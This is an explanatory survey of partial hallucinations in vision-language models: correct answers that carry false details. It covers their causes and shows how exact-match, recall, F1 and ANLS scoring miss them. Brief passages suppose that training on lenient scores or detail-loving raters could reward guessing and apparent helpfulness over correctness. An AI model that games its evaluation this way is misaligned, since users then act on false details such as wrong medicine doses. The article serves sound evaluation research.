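# Partial hallucinations in multimodal model answers: why exact-match and recall scores miss false details added to correct responses

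## Correct answers that carry a false detail

A partial hallucination is a response from an AI model that answers the question correctly but also asserts something the evidence does not support. "Hallucination" usually means fluent output with false or baseless content, and "partial" means that the main point is right. *Visual-RAG* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the true answer is "black and white" and a model answers "black and white with yellow dots", adding dots that do not exist.

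The example comes from research on vision-language models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which take images or video together with text as input and write text as output. Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a question in words from an image, a set of images or a video. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions. Each question has a reference answer, which is stored as correct and is often one to three words long. Visual-RAG is a benchmark of 400 text questions about plants and animals, such as what colour the stamens of *Chamaecrista nictitans* are. In the main tests, the model also gets photographs of the species and has to work out the answer from them, although only some show the part in question.

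A response to such a question usually contains a core answer and added details. The core answer is the part that answers the question, here "black and white". An added detail is any other claim, true or false. It is unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or does not establish it. A partial hallucination is a response with a correct core answer and at least one unsupported detail.

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, use nearly the same definition for text-only questions: the main answer is correct, but the model adds incorrect or unsupported details. They tested 17 language models on 827 questions in Arabic. Annotators labelled such responses "no hallucination" and recorded the wrong words separately, so these errors can easily drop out of a headline figure. The separate tally ranges from 0.00 to 0.04 and is marked as a percentage. But 0.04 percent of 827 answers is a third of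 one answer, so the figures are almost certainly proportions. That would put the worst model at about four answers in a hundred, even though the prompt asked for brief answers without additional details. Wrong numbers and wrong names were the most common additions.

### Four kinds of added detail

Only some added details are faults. If a model is shown a photograph of a black and white dog asleep on a sofa and asked "What colour is the dog?", it might follow the correct answer with any of the details below.

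| Kind of added detail | Invented example, after "black and white" | Hallucination on a narrow definition? | Hallucination on a broad definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and true, and it bears on the question | "with most of the white on its chest" | No | No |
| True but irrelevant to the question | "and it is lying on a sofa" | No | No |
| The photograph does not settle it | "and it is two years old" | No | Yes |
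| The photograph contradicts it | "with yellow dots" | Yes | Yes |

The detail about the sofa is irrelevant but true. Some graders still note such details (the Visual-RAG grading prompt has a "Redundant" tag for them). Everyone agrees that the yellow dots are wrong, but there is disagreement about the dog's age.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, define hallucination narrowly. They break a response into single claims and label each one true, false or unknown by comparing it with a reference world, which is whatever the evaluator treats as the truth, such as a document, a database or an image. The response counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a model names the capital of Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a population of two million, although the document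 provided to the model states that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital. The response is a hallucination because the claim about the capital is false. The population claim is only unknown, so it would not have made the response a hallucination on its own.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination broadly. Its annotators marked the hallucinated words in a collection of 20,000 answers, including content that the image contradicts and content that it fails to support, such as any statement "more specific than it should be". Under this definition, it is a hallucination to place a generic tropical beach in Thailand, or to call a man a "teacher" when nothing in the picture identifies him as one. Answers can still include details inferred from visible evidence, so "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background.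 Prompts for automatic graders often use similarly broad definitions. The prompt in *PAIQ* (2026) covers "false, contradictory, or unsupported content", and the one in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) covers information "not present or implied in the image".

The split predates vision-language models. Researchers on summarisation distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source and may well be true. Both are objectionable in a summary, which should contain only what the document contains. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) ties the status of added content more generally to the task and the expected scope of the output. This criterion is hard to apply to VQA because the expected scope changes from question to question.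 Saying what colour a dog is requires only the picture, but saying what breed it is and whether that breed sheds requires knowledge that no photograph contains.

Whether a detail counts as "unsupported" also depends on what the evaluator accepts as evidence. In *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) count a response as hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the image (a failure of faithfulness) or with established world knowledge (a failure of factuality). A correct remark about the history of a dog's breed is consistent with both, so it is not a hallucination by this definition. Under the annotation guidelines of Mickus and colleagues, it generally would be, because the annotator cannot verify it from the picture.

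For questions about what a picture shows, the broad definition seems the better default. When a model states the dog's age as flatly as its colour, readers can't tell the guess from the observation, even if the guess is right. The drawback is that a strict grader will sometimes penalise a true and useful remark. Keeping a separate "unknown" label, as Liu and colleagues recommend, at least stops graders from recording such remarks as false.

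In practice, researchers mix the two definitions, even within a single project. Mickus and colleagues gave their human annotators the broad definition, but the prompt for their AI judge describes hallucinations as information that "contradicts the image". In *S-EMBER*, a benchmark of questions about video from smart glasses, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report one accuracy figure that allows extra details if they do not contradict the reference answers, and another that disqualifies a response for any detail absent from them, "regardless of its factual validity". However, the prompt for their judge is more lenient than the second rule. If the reference has "blue car" and the model answers "a blue car parked on the street", the judge may accept the street as plausible. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each team treated plausible extra details.

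Hedged answers are harder to label. Alansari and Luqman do not count a cautious answer as a hallucination. Mickus and colleagues regard expressions of uncertainty as desirable and tell annotators to leave the hedge unmarked, but their detailed guidelines also require annotators to check whether the image supports the underlying claim. Annotators following those instructions could either mark "It looks about two years old" as a hallucination or leave it unmarked.

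### Errors that look similar

An incomplete answer is the reverse of a partial hallucination. If the truth is "black and white" and the model answers "black", the response is true but leaves something out. Graders often call such answers "partial" too, which can be confusing. The Visual-RAG grading prompt gives a "partial score" to an answer that omits a key feature and deducts marks for invented features on the same scale, so readers cannot tell from a middling score alone whether the model omitted a feature or invented one. Mickus and colleagues separate the two by judging only whether what the model wrote is true of the image, not how much of the image it covered.

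Omission can still do harm. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) lists it as a separate error alongside fabrication and misreading, with the example of a medicine description that leaves out a warning label. But finding an omission requires a list of what the answer should have contained, whereas finding a partial hallucination requires checking the details it gives.

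In a wholly wrong answer, the core is incorrect. The survey of multimodal hallucination gives the example of a model that describes COVID-19-affected lungs in a chest X-ray as healthy. Wrong answers often include invented details too. In one item from the collection of Mickus and colleagues, a model is asked what the black sheep is doing and answers that it is grazing with its head lowered to the lawn. All three annotators marked the words for "black sheep" as an invention. The lowered head is also unsupported, but the response is not a partial hallucination because it has no correct core.

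A model can also reach the right answer from the wrong evidence. Wang and colleagues test for this by asking for both an answer and the stretch of video that supports it. Relative to human annotators, the strongest results were 52 percent on answering and 59 percent on locating the evidence, but only 43 percent on doing both for the same question. For example, a model may correctly answer that the keys were on the kitchen counter but point to a minute of video in which no keys appear. A response that contains only the answer has no unsupported details, even if the model used the wrong evidence. But if the model adds a reason that the video doesn't support, such as "you put them there after unpacking the shopping", that reason is an added detail and the response becomes a partial hallucination.

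### Why a small false detail matters

People act on the details a model adds to its answers. Suppose a cook who cannot see well photographs a frozen meal and asks what it is. The model correctly answers that it is a vegetable lasagne, but adds that it needs 25 minutes in the oven, when the printed time is 45. Or suppose someone photographs a medicine box and asks which drug it holds. The model names the right drug but adds that the tablets are 200mg, when the printed dose is 100mg. If the person had asked about the dose, the core answer would have been wrong. Because the question was about the name, a grader who checks only the name will pass the response despite the dangerous addition.

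The errors in the two invented scenes are real. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. The first descriptions were very accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. Of the answers to follow-up questions, 22 percent contained hallucinations, rising to 34.6 percent when users wanted text or graphics interpreted. Many were subtle: a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, 100mg confused with 200mg. Participants nonetheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. The hallucination rates include any follow-up answers that were wrong throughout, so they are an upper limit on partial hallucinations in those conversations. The app ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken,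 so the rates may have changed, but the kind of mistake is a more durable finding.

The correct part of a response plausibly makes the false part more believable. A reader who can confirm that the box holds lasagne has some reason to believe the rest. Chen, Iyer and Pavel note that small errors, such as one wrong number in the description of a chart, are difficult to detect in a long description that is otherwise correct. They also tested a remedy with 15 blind and low-vision participants. Showing where several model responses to the same image agreed and differed made participants 4.9 times as likely to identify unreliable claims as showing a single description did.

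Two studies outside VQA support the same conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained planted errors. Those who flagged the error reported much lower trust and agreement, while those who missed it reported levels close to those for flawless reasoning. This comparison cannot show that missing the error caused the higher trust, because trusting readers may also check less. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which covered repeated conversations, participants learned to discount a bad adviser only if they received explicit feedback on the right answers. Without it, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. In everyday use, an undercooked lasagne gives the user some sign that the answer was wrong, but a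 wrong tablet strength may give no sign, or give it too late.

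## How a model comes to add an unsupported detail

A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An encoder first divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting component converts those lists into the format the language model uses for text. The language model takes the converted patches and the question and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and calculates again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

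Each new word therefore depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. Suppose a model has just answered "black and white" to the question about the dog. The core answer is complete, and a response that ends there has no added detail. But if the next word is "with", the sentence needs a noun, and the model will probably supply one even if the dog has no other markings. In ordinary generation, the model doesn't go back and delete the "with".

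Statements early in an answer also tend to be more reliable. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies from memory and checked each stated fact. About 97 percent of the facts in the first sentence were correct, compared with about 91 percent in the rest of the text.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models add false details later in an answer. Some of their studies show only that false details correlate with something else, such as long answers or low attention to the image. Direct evidence of a cause comes only from the studies that change the image, the prompt or the model's internals and measure whether the false details change too.

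### Familiar scenes and familiar phrases

A language model learns which words usually appear together. Kitchens often contain microwaves, so a description of a kitchen makes the word "microwave" likely even if the photograph shows none. Researchers call these learned associations "priors".

Priors can produce detailed descriptions without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time, without mentioning that the image was missing. They invented details such as car licence plates and expiry dates. This shows that text alone can lead a model to produce a specific false detail, but not that the same process is at work when the model has an image.

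Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, came closer to the normal case by using photographs with one object edited out. They blacked out only the object named in a yes-or-no question, such as a baseball glove, and kept the rest of the scene. On one benchmark, seven open models still said 67 to 94 percent of the time that the object was there. Because a black silhouette can reveal what it covers, the researchers also replaced the object with an unrelated one. Six models then wrongly answered "yes" in 27 to 63 percent of cases. With no image, accuracy fell to roughly chance level, so the wording of the question cannot explain the wrong answers by itself, and the surrounding scene must have contributed.

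*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. The models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity, and most often missed rare ones, such as fractures. This is consistent with the models relying on how often each finding occurs in their training data, but the evidence is only correlational because the study did not vary that data.

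### Attention to the image as the text grows

A model may also add false details because it relies less on the image as its answer gets longer. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) propose this hypothesis in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*. They had LLaVA-NeXT write long image descriptions, and annotators marked the false objects. Two common detection methods failed on objects mentioned after about the 192nd token. One used the probability of the word, and the other counted how often the object recurred in 40 new descriptions.

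Lee and colleagues then asked the same model a separate question about each object, such as "Is there a cup in the photo?" The answers separated false objects from real ones with a score of 81.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Counting recurrences scored 73.5, and word probability scored 57.5. The model could therefore often reject an object it had written into its own description. This result fits the hypothesis, but it does not measure how much the model relied on the image.

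Other researchers have tried to measure this through attention. When a model calculates the next token, it gives each image patch and each earlier word a weight that determines how much information it draws from there. Units called attention heads do this in parallel within every layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that the share of attention going to the image fell steadily as responses grew, in every model they examined. False words clustered late in the response, where that share was low. *AdaIAT* (2026) compared 22,015 mentions of real objects with 9,473 mentions of false ones and found that the real objects typically received 1 to 1.5 times as much image attention.

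Both findings are correlations, and not all studies agree. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference in image attention between real and false objects, although it used the same model (LLaVA-1.5-7B) and the same collection of photographs as *AdaIAT*. The choice of layers may explain the disagreement. Wang's team averaged over layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image dominates, while the comparison in *AdaIAT* shows layers 5 to 18.

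Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, also found high attention during errors. In one of their examples, a model wrongly answers that a cricket bat is under the batter's body, and its attention to the image peaks at the layer that outputs the wrong word. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) reports a training experiment that counts against a simple remedy. Giving extra weight to words classed as positively dependent on the image helped the model recognise more objects but also raised the hallucination rate. Total attention to the image therefore looks like a poor guide to whether a detail is true.

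A simpler possibility is that the model runs out of things to report. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They cropped photographs to about a third of their area, which left fewer objects to describe. Separately, they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier in the response, though neither should have had much effect if length alone were responsible. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model fills out the response with things that would fit the scene.

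Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about text. When they falsified a fact in the first sentence of a biography, the rest was no less accurate than before (91.2 percent of facts correct, against 90.8 percent). Longer preceding text did not reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, which suggests that it had used up the facts it could recall most reliably.

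If that also holds for images, elaborating is especially risky when a model answers a short visual question. Perhaps only one or two facts are relevant to a question about the colour of a dog, and the core answer already states them.

### Training and prompts that ask for more

Developers usually train a model further on ratings of its answers. If the raters like full answers and do not check every detail, this training could teach the model to keep adding detail when it could have stopped. An automatic score that ignores added errors could have the same effect. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, mention as background that such training rewards apparent helpfulness over correctness, but their experiments do not test this. A direct test would train two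 copies of one model on ratings that differ only in how they treat extra detail.

The evidence about prompts is much stronger, because researchers can change the prompt while keeping the image fixed. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses images whose objects a model counts correctly when asked directly. The model is then asked to describe too many objects, for example "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. When the image contained two to four objects, the three models tested repeated the false number in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases. With more than four, the figure approached 80 to 90 percent. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. An inability to count cannot explain these errors, since the models had already counted the objects correctly.

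The researchers also replaced the output of three to ten attention heads in each model with an average. The models then agreed with the false number in 1–10 percent of cases, down from 43–64 percent, and gave the true number in 71–78 percent, up from 31–46 percent. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. The original heads also mattered when the prompt named a wrong colour.

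Jiang and colleagues made 800 artificial images in which the thing asked about is missing or unreadable, such as a clock that shows no valid time, and paired each with five prompts ranging in tone from a neutral question to a coercive demand. At the highest pressure, most of the nine models invented a time in nearly every case. But several almost never claimed to see an absent object at any level of pressure, and some gave in more at medium pressure than at high pressure. The invented detail in these tests is the core answer, so the tests show how pressure affects a model but don't measure how often it produces partial hallucinations.

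### Retrieved images that resemble the right one

Some systems search a database for pictures before they answer. A search by appearance can return the wrong species, and *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a plant search that returns horehound, a look-alike. The yellow dots in the Visual-RAG example could have arisen this way. If four photographs show the right animal and a fifth shows a spotted relative, a model might read every picture correctly but still add a false detail, by taking "black and white" from the four and the dots from the fifth.

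In experiments reported in *MRAG-Suite* (2025), adding distracting items to the retrieved material increased the number of unsupported clauses in the answers and lowered accuracy. When a filter made the questions harder, the average long answer grew from 45 to 60 words without becoming more factual, and an automatic checker flagged many of the extra sentences as unsupported.

### How length and error are linked

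HalluScore, the Arabic benchmark, also allows a comparison of partial hallucination rates with answer length. Read as proportions, the rates that Alansari and Luqman published for some of their models are:

| Model | Average answer length (words) | Partial hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 24.6 | about 3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 21.7 | about 3% |
| Grok 4 | 13.9 | about 4% |
| Noon | 12.2 | about 1% |
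| Qwen3 80B | 9.5 | about 3% |
| GPT-5 | 7.9 | about 1% |
| o3 | 5.2 | under 0.5% |

Alansari and Luqman suggest that wordiness may raise the risk of unsupported details. Across all 17 models, the correlation between answer length and the partial hallucination rate is about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

That figure probably overstates the link. Only a correct answer can become a partial hallucination, and some of the terse models were mostly wrong. Even Noon, an Arabic model whose answers were of medium length, gave a factual hallucination as its main answer 85 percent of the time, so it had few correct answers to add a false detail to. Counting partial hallucinations as a share of the answers without a factual hallucination lowers the correlation to about 0.4. Both correlations are rough because the table gives the rates only to the nearest percent. The models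 also differ in many ways besides answer length.

The benchmark contains no images, so it cannot test whether a model misreads them, and its results may not carry over to VQA. HalluCXR does use images, and longer answers there also contained more errors, with a correlation of 0.44. But open-ended requests produced both longer answers and more errors than yes-or-no questions, so question type could account for much of the link. Wang and Li also counted omissions as hallucinations.

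In another text-only study, Zhao and colleagues raised the requested length of a biography from 100 to 500 words, and the share of correct facts fell from 94.5 to 90.5 percent. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell less, from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

Even if accuracy did not fall at all, longer answers would contain errors more often. Suppose each added claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single claim is then true with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* claims are true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that the response contains at least one false claim is therefore

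1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5 percent, this gives 23 percent for five added claims and 40 percent for ten. A model that gets 95 percent of its added details right would still include at least one false detail in about two in five of its correct answers if it added ten details to each.

Real claims are not independent. A model that mistakes a dog for a sheep may go on to mention wool, grazing and a flock. For the same average *p*, errors that cluster like this leave more responses free of error than the formula predicts. If ten claims were always all true or all false together, the chance of at least one error would be 5 percent instead of 40. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines whether one false statement leads to further ones. In the biographies, Zhao and colleagues found only a weak link of this kind. A fact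 was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), and the effect then vanished.

*p* also changes within a response. If the model writes the safest claims first, each later claim is riskier than the last, and extrapolating from short answers will underestimate the errors in long ones. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), asking two text models for answers of about 256 tokens, instead of leaving the length open, cut their hallucination rates from 84 and 73 percent to 12 and 15 percent. If those rates count responses with at least one error and *p* stayed the same, the unrestricted answers would need about 14 and 8 times as many claims to fit the formula. It seems more likely that asking for a shorter answer also changed which claims the models made.

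### Misreading or habit?

It is still unclear how often a false detail comes from misreading the image and how often from a habit of language. In the best attempt to separate the two, Wang and colleagues located the region of the image that received the most attention when a model named an object that wasn't there. They then covered that region and had the model describe the image again.

When the false object disappeared, the region was often blurred or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking patch that the model had called a bowl. In other cases, the object remained and the model's attention moved elsewhere, as with the microwave in a kitchen that has none. Among the false objects in descriptions of 500 photographs, misreadings like the bowl outnumbered objects added from habit, like the microwave, by about two to one.

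This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than the attention measurements, but the ratio comes from a single small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Covering part of an image might also change a description for unrelated reasons. To rule that out, researchers need to cover an equally large region elsewhere and compare the descriptions. Describing a blurred patch as a bowl also requires some expectation of bowls, so both causes can contribute to the same error.

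Experiments on models' internal workings suggest that false details can come from both the image encoder and the language model. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, compared intact documents with damaged copies. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which parts affect the answer. The errors were strongly associated with the image encoder, and the text stage could then amplify them. The heads that copy false numbers from prompts seem to belong to the language side. Two models in the experiment on those heads share a language model but have different image encoders, and half of their ten most influential heads were the same. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also used activation patching, and it distinguishes a pathway that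 ties answers to the image from one that produces hallucinations. Neither the damaged-document experiment nor the misleading-prompt experiment shows whether errors of perception or errors of copying are more common in ordinary answers, because each used inputs that bring out one kind.

For partial hallucinations, a better test would keep the correct core answer fixed and change only the image. For the model that wrote "black and white with yellow dots", a researcher could supply the words "black and white with" and measure the probability that the model continues with "yellow dots" when given the original photograph, the photograph with the dog's coat covered, the photograph with an equally large area of background covered, and no photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) already compares a model's whole responses with and without the image, but not single details.

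If the model misread a patch of light on the coat, covering the coat should make it much less likely to mention the dots, and covering the background should not. If the dots come from a habit of phrasing, the model should be about as likely to mention them even without a photograph. The edited photographs of Lan and colleagues give good reason to consider an intermediate possibility, that the rest of the scene suggested the dots. In that case, the model could still mention them when the coat is covered but not when the photograph is removed.

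## What exact-match, recall and overlap scores do with an added detail

VQA benchmarks often contain thousands of questions, so researchers usually leave the grading to a program. The simplest programs score a response by comparing its words or letters with those of the reference answer, without using the image. They are cheap to run and always give the same response the same score. But an added detail can reduce a response's score to zero under one of these methods and leave it unchanged under another.

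### How the scores work

Under strict exact match, a response scores 1 if it equals the reference answer after normalisation and 0 if it doesn't. Normalisation usually means ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. Some researchers also remove common words such as "the".

People word their answers differently, so several benchmarks store ten people's answers to each question. VQA accuracy makes use of all ten. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *LaKo*, give the formula as

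VQA accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1).

An answer scores 1 if three or more annotators gave it, and 0.33 if only one did. The comparison with each annotator's answer is still strict. According to *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025), this is the official scoring method for VQAv2 and TextVQA, two widely used benchmarks.

Inclusion match is more lenient because it gives a response a score of 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Some papers also call this "exact match", which causes confusion.

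Other scores give partial credit for shared words:

token recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

token precision = shared words ÷ words in the response

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall measures how much of the reference answer the response contains, and precision measures how much of the response also appears in the reference answer. F1 combines them and is low if either one is low.

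ROUGE is a family of similar scores from research on summarisation. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. For ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, recall is

shared sequences ÷ sequences in the reference answer,

where a sequence is one word or two. For ROUGE-L, it is the length of the longest shared series divided by the length of the reference answer. Each score also has a precision and an F1 version.

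Questions about documents usually call for a score that works with letters instead of words. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. In the form that *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) gives,

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer string.

A response scores 0 if its normalized edit distance from the reference answer is 0.5 or more. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. The average score over all questions is the Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS).

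*Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced ANLS for questions about text in photographs. If a model finds the right shop sign but misreads a letter, ANLS lowers the score only slightly. If more than half of the answer is wrong, the 0.5 cut-off reduces the score to zero, because the model has probably picked the wrong piece of text. *InfographicVQA* (2021) gives much the same reason for the cut-off, and *DocIntent* (2026) still uses it for questions about documents.

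### Five responses to one question

Suppose the question is "What colour is the bird?" and the reference answer is "black and white". The bird also has orange feet but no yellow dots. The table shows scores for five possible responses, with common words counted.

| Response | Quality | Strict exact match | Inclusion match | Token recall | Token precision | F1 | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
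| "black and white" | Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "black and white with yellow dots" | Correct core, false detail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.47, cut to 0 |
| "black and white with orange feet" | Correct core, true detail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.47, cut to 0 |
| "white" | Incomplete | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33, cut to 0 |
| "brown and white" | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

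The response that falsely mentions dots and the one that correctly mentions feet get the same result on every score. Each repeats the reference answer and adds three words, or 17 characters including spaces. The reference answer mentions neither dots nor feet, so comparing the responses with it can't show which addition is true.

The other ROUGE and VQA scores don't separate the two long responses either. The F1 versions of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L give the same figures as the F1 column. ROUGE-2 is 0.57 for both long responses and 0.5 for "brown and white". If all ten annotators wrote "black and white", VQA accuracy is the same as strict exact match. If three of the ten wrote only "white", then "white" also scores 1. Extra annotators therefore help short alternatives get credit, but the response with orange feet would get credit only if some of them had written exactly the same phrase.

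F1 also ranks the responses badly. The wrong answer, "brown and white", scores as high as the two responses with a correct core, and higher than "white", which is incomplete but true. A pass mark can't fix this, because any mark low enough to accept the response with orange feet also accepts the one with yellow dots and the one with the brown bird.

Part of this ranking depends on the word "and". If the program removes "and" and "with" before counting, "brown and white" falls to 0.5 and "white" rises to 0.67. This small change in normalisation reverses the order of the wrong answer and the incomplete one, but the two long responses, one with a true addition and one with a false addition, stay tied at 0.67.

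More generally, suppose a response contains all *m* words of the reference answer and *k* others. Its recall is 1, its precision is *m* ÷ (*m* + *k*), and its F1 is

2*m* ÷ (2*m* + *k*).

F1 therefore falls with the number of extra words, whatever they mean. "The bird is black and white" adds three words but no new claim, and it also scores 0.67. With a one-word reference answer, five extra words lower F1 to 0.29.

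Once a response contains the reference answer, added text can't lower its recall or inclusion score. If the reference answer is "black and white", the response "The bird is not black and white" gets full marks on both. If the reference answer is a single common colour, a list of every common colour also gets full marks. Training a model to maximise either score would therefore reward guessing.

Edit similarity has a different weakness. If a response is the reference answer followed by extra text, its score depends only on the lengths of the two parts. With *n* characters in the reference answer and *k* in the addition, the similarity is *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*), and the response scores above 0 only if the addition is shorter than the reference answer. "Black and white" has 15 characters, so the response with the 17 extra characters about yellow dots scores 0. With a false detail of 14 characters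 or fewer, it would score above 0. Suppose the reference answer for a photograph of a medicine box is "paracetamol 500mg tablets" and the model adds ", take four" when the dose on the box is two. The response scores 0.69, as it would with any other 11 characters added.

A tolerance for misread letters can also hide a serious error in the core answer. If the reference answer is "200mg" and the model answers "100mg", the score is 0.8 because only one of the five characters is wrong. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023), a benchmark that uses ANLS, acknowledges part of the problem. It states that the score can allow for reading and formatting errors, but that evaluating generated text "requires more research".

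### Exact match and the yellow dots

Wu and colleagues, who devised the yellow-dots example, write that the dots remain "undetected under exact-match criteria". This is true of inclusion match, but strict exact match gives the response a 0. The mistake is easy to make because papers call both scores "exact match", and readers often can't tell from a results table which one was used.

A response that passes strict exact match contains only the reference answer, so it can't be a partial hallucination unless the reference answer is itself wrong. A model that scores 80 percent on strict exact match has therefore added no false detail to at least 80 percent of its answers. With an inclusion score of 80 percent, every response that passes could in principle contain a false detail.

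But strict exact match doesn't identify the false detail either. It gives the same score of 0 to the responses with the yellow dots, the orange feet and the brown bird, and to the plain sentence "The bird is black and white". To count partial hallucinations, a researcher would have to read the responses that scored 0. For models that answer in full sentences, that could be nearly all of them.

### Why matching became more lenient

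Strict matching suited the first systems researchers tested with it. Many of these chose from a fixed list of short answers, so they couldn't add anything. When systems began to write their own answers, the answers were often still short. LaKo, a system by Chen, Huang and colleagues, looks up general knowledge and then writes an answer. Its answers averaged 1.23 words, and the reference answers in its two benchmarks averaged 1.2 and 1.3.

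Chen and colleagues note that exact matching still rejects answers such as "oven" when the reference answer is "in oven", so they also reported two lenient scores. Under the first, a response counts as correct if it contains a reference answer or is contained in one. Under the second, it counts as correct if it shares a word stem with a reference answer, so "happy" matches "happiness". On OK-VQA, a benchmark whose questions need outside knowledge, LaKo scored 47.0 percent with exact matching, 53.1 percent with inclusion and 54.0 percent with stems.

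Some of the extra six or seven points surely come from good answers like "oven". But the first lenient rule also accepts "white" for "black and white", and the second, if read literally, accepts "brown and white", so the higher scores don't measure how many good answers strict matching missed. The answers were also only about one word long, which left little room for an added detail, true or false.

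That changed when developers trained vision-language models to hold conversations. Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023), in *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, list correct responses that string matching fails:

| Response | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| "The white substance is icing." | "icing" |
| "They are surfing on a wave." | "surfing" |
| "A cell phone." | "phone" |
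| "Rainbow cake. The image shows a table with a rainbow cake on it." | "rainbow" |

The effect on a whole benchmark could be large. LLaVA, an early conversational model, scored 0.38 percent by VQA accuracy on A-OKVQA, another benchmark that needs general knowledge. When Awal and colleagues had a language model shorten each response to a few words before matching, LLaVA's score rose to 50.71 percent, close to the 53.17 percent of the best model in the comparison. Kosmos-2's score rose from 13.73 to 39.67 percent, so both models' low scores had mostly reflected how they phrased their answers.

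Another result from the same experiments supports this. Giving Kosmos-2 a few example questions with short answers raised its score by 16.3 points under plain string matching, but by only 0.5 points when a language model shortened the responses before scoring. The examples had taught Kosmos-2 the expected format but hardly made its answers more accurate.

Shortening solves the problem of verbose correct answers, but it makes partial hallucinations harder to find. A program that reduces "black and white with yellow dots" to a short answer will presumably keep "black and white" and delete "with yellow dots". The shortened response would then pass even strict exact match. In a smaller example, the last response in the table of examples mentions a table under the cake, and its score after shortening would be the same if that detail were false.

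Researchers had good reason to relax strict matching, which could rank a capable model below a weak one because the capable model answered in full sentences. Inclusion match and shortening fix this by ignoring the rest of the sentence, so they miss any unsupported detail there.

### High agreement with human graders

There is evidence that inclusion match agrees with human judgment. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, using text-only questions in five languages about capital cities, countries and official languages. They counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capitalization. They rejected strict matching because "Italian is the official language of Italy" is as correct as "Italian".

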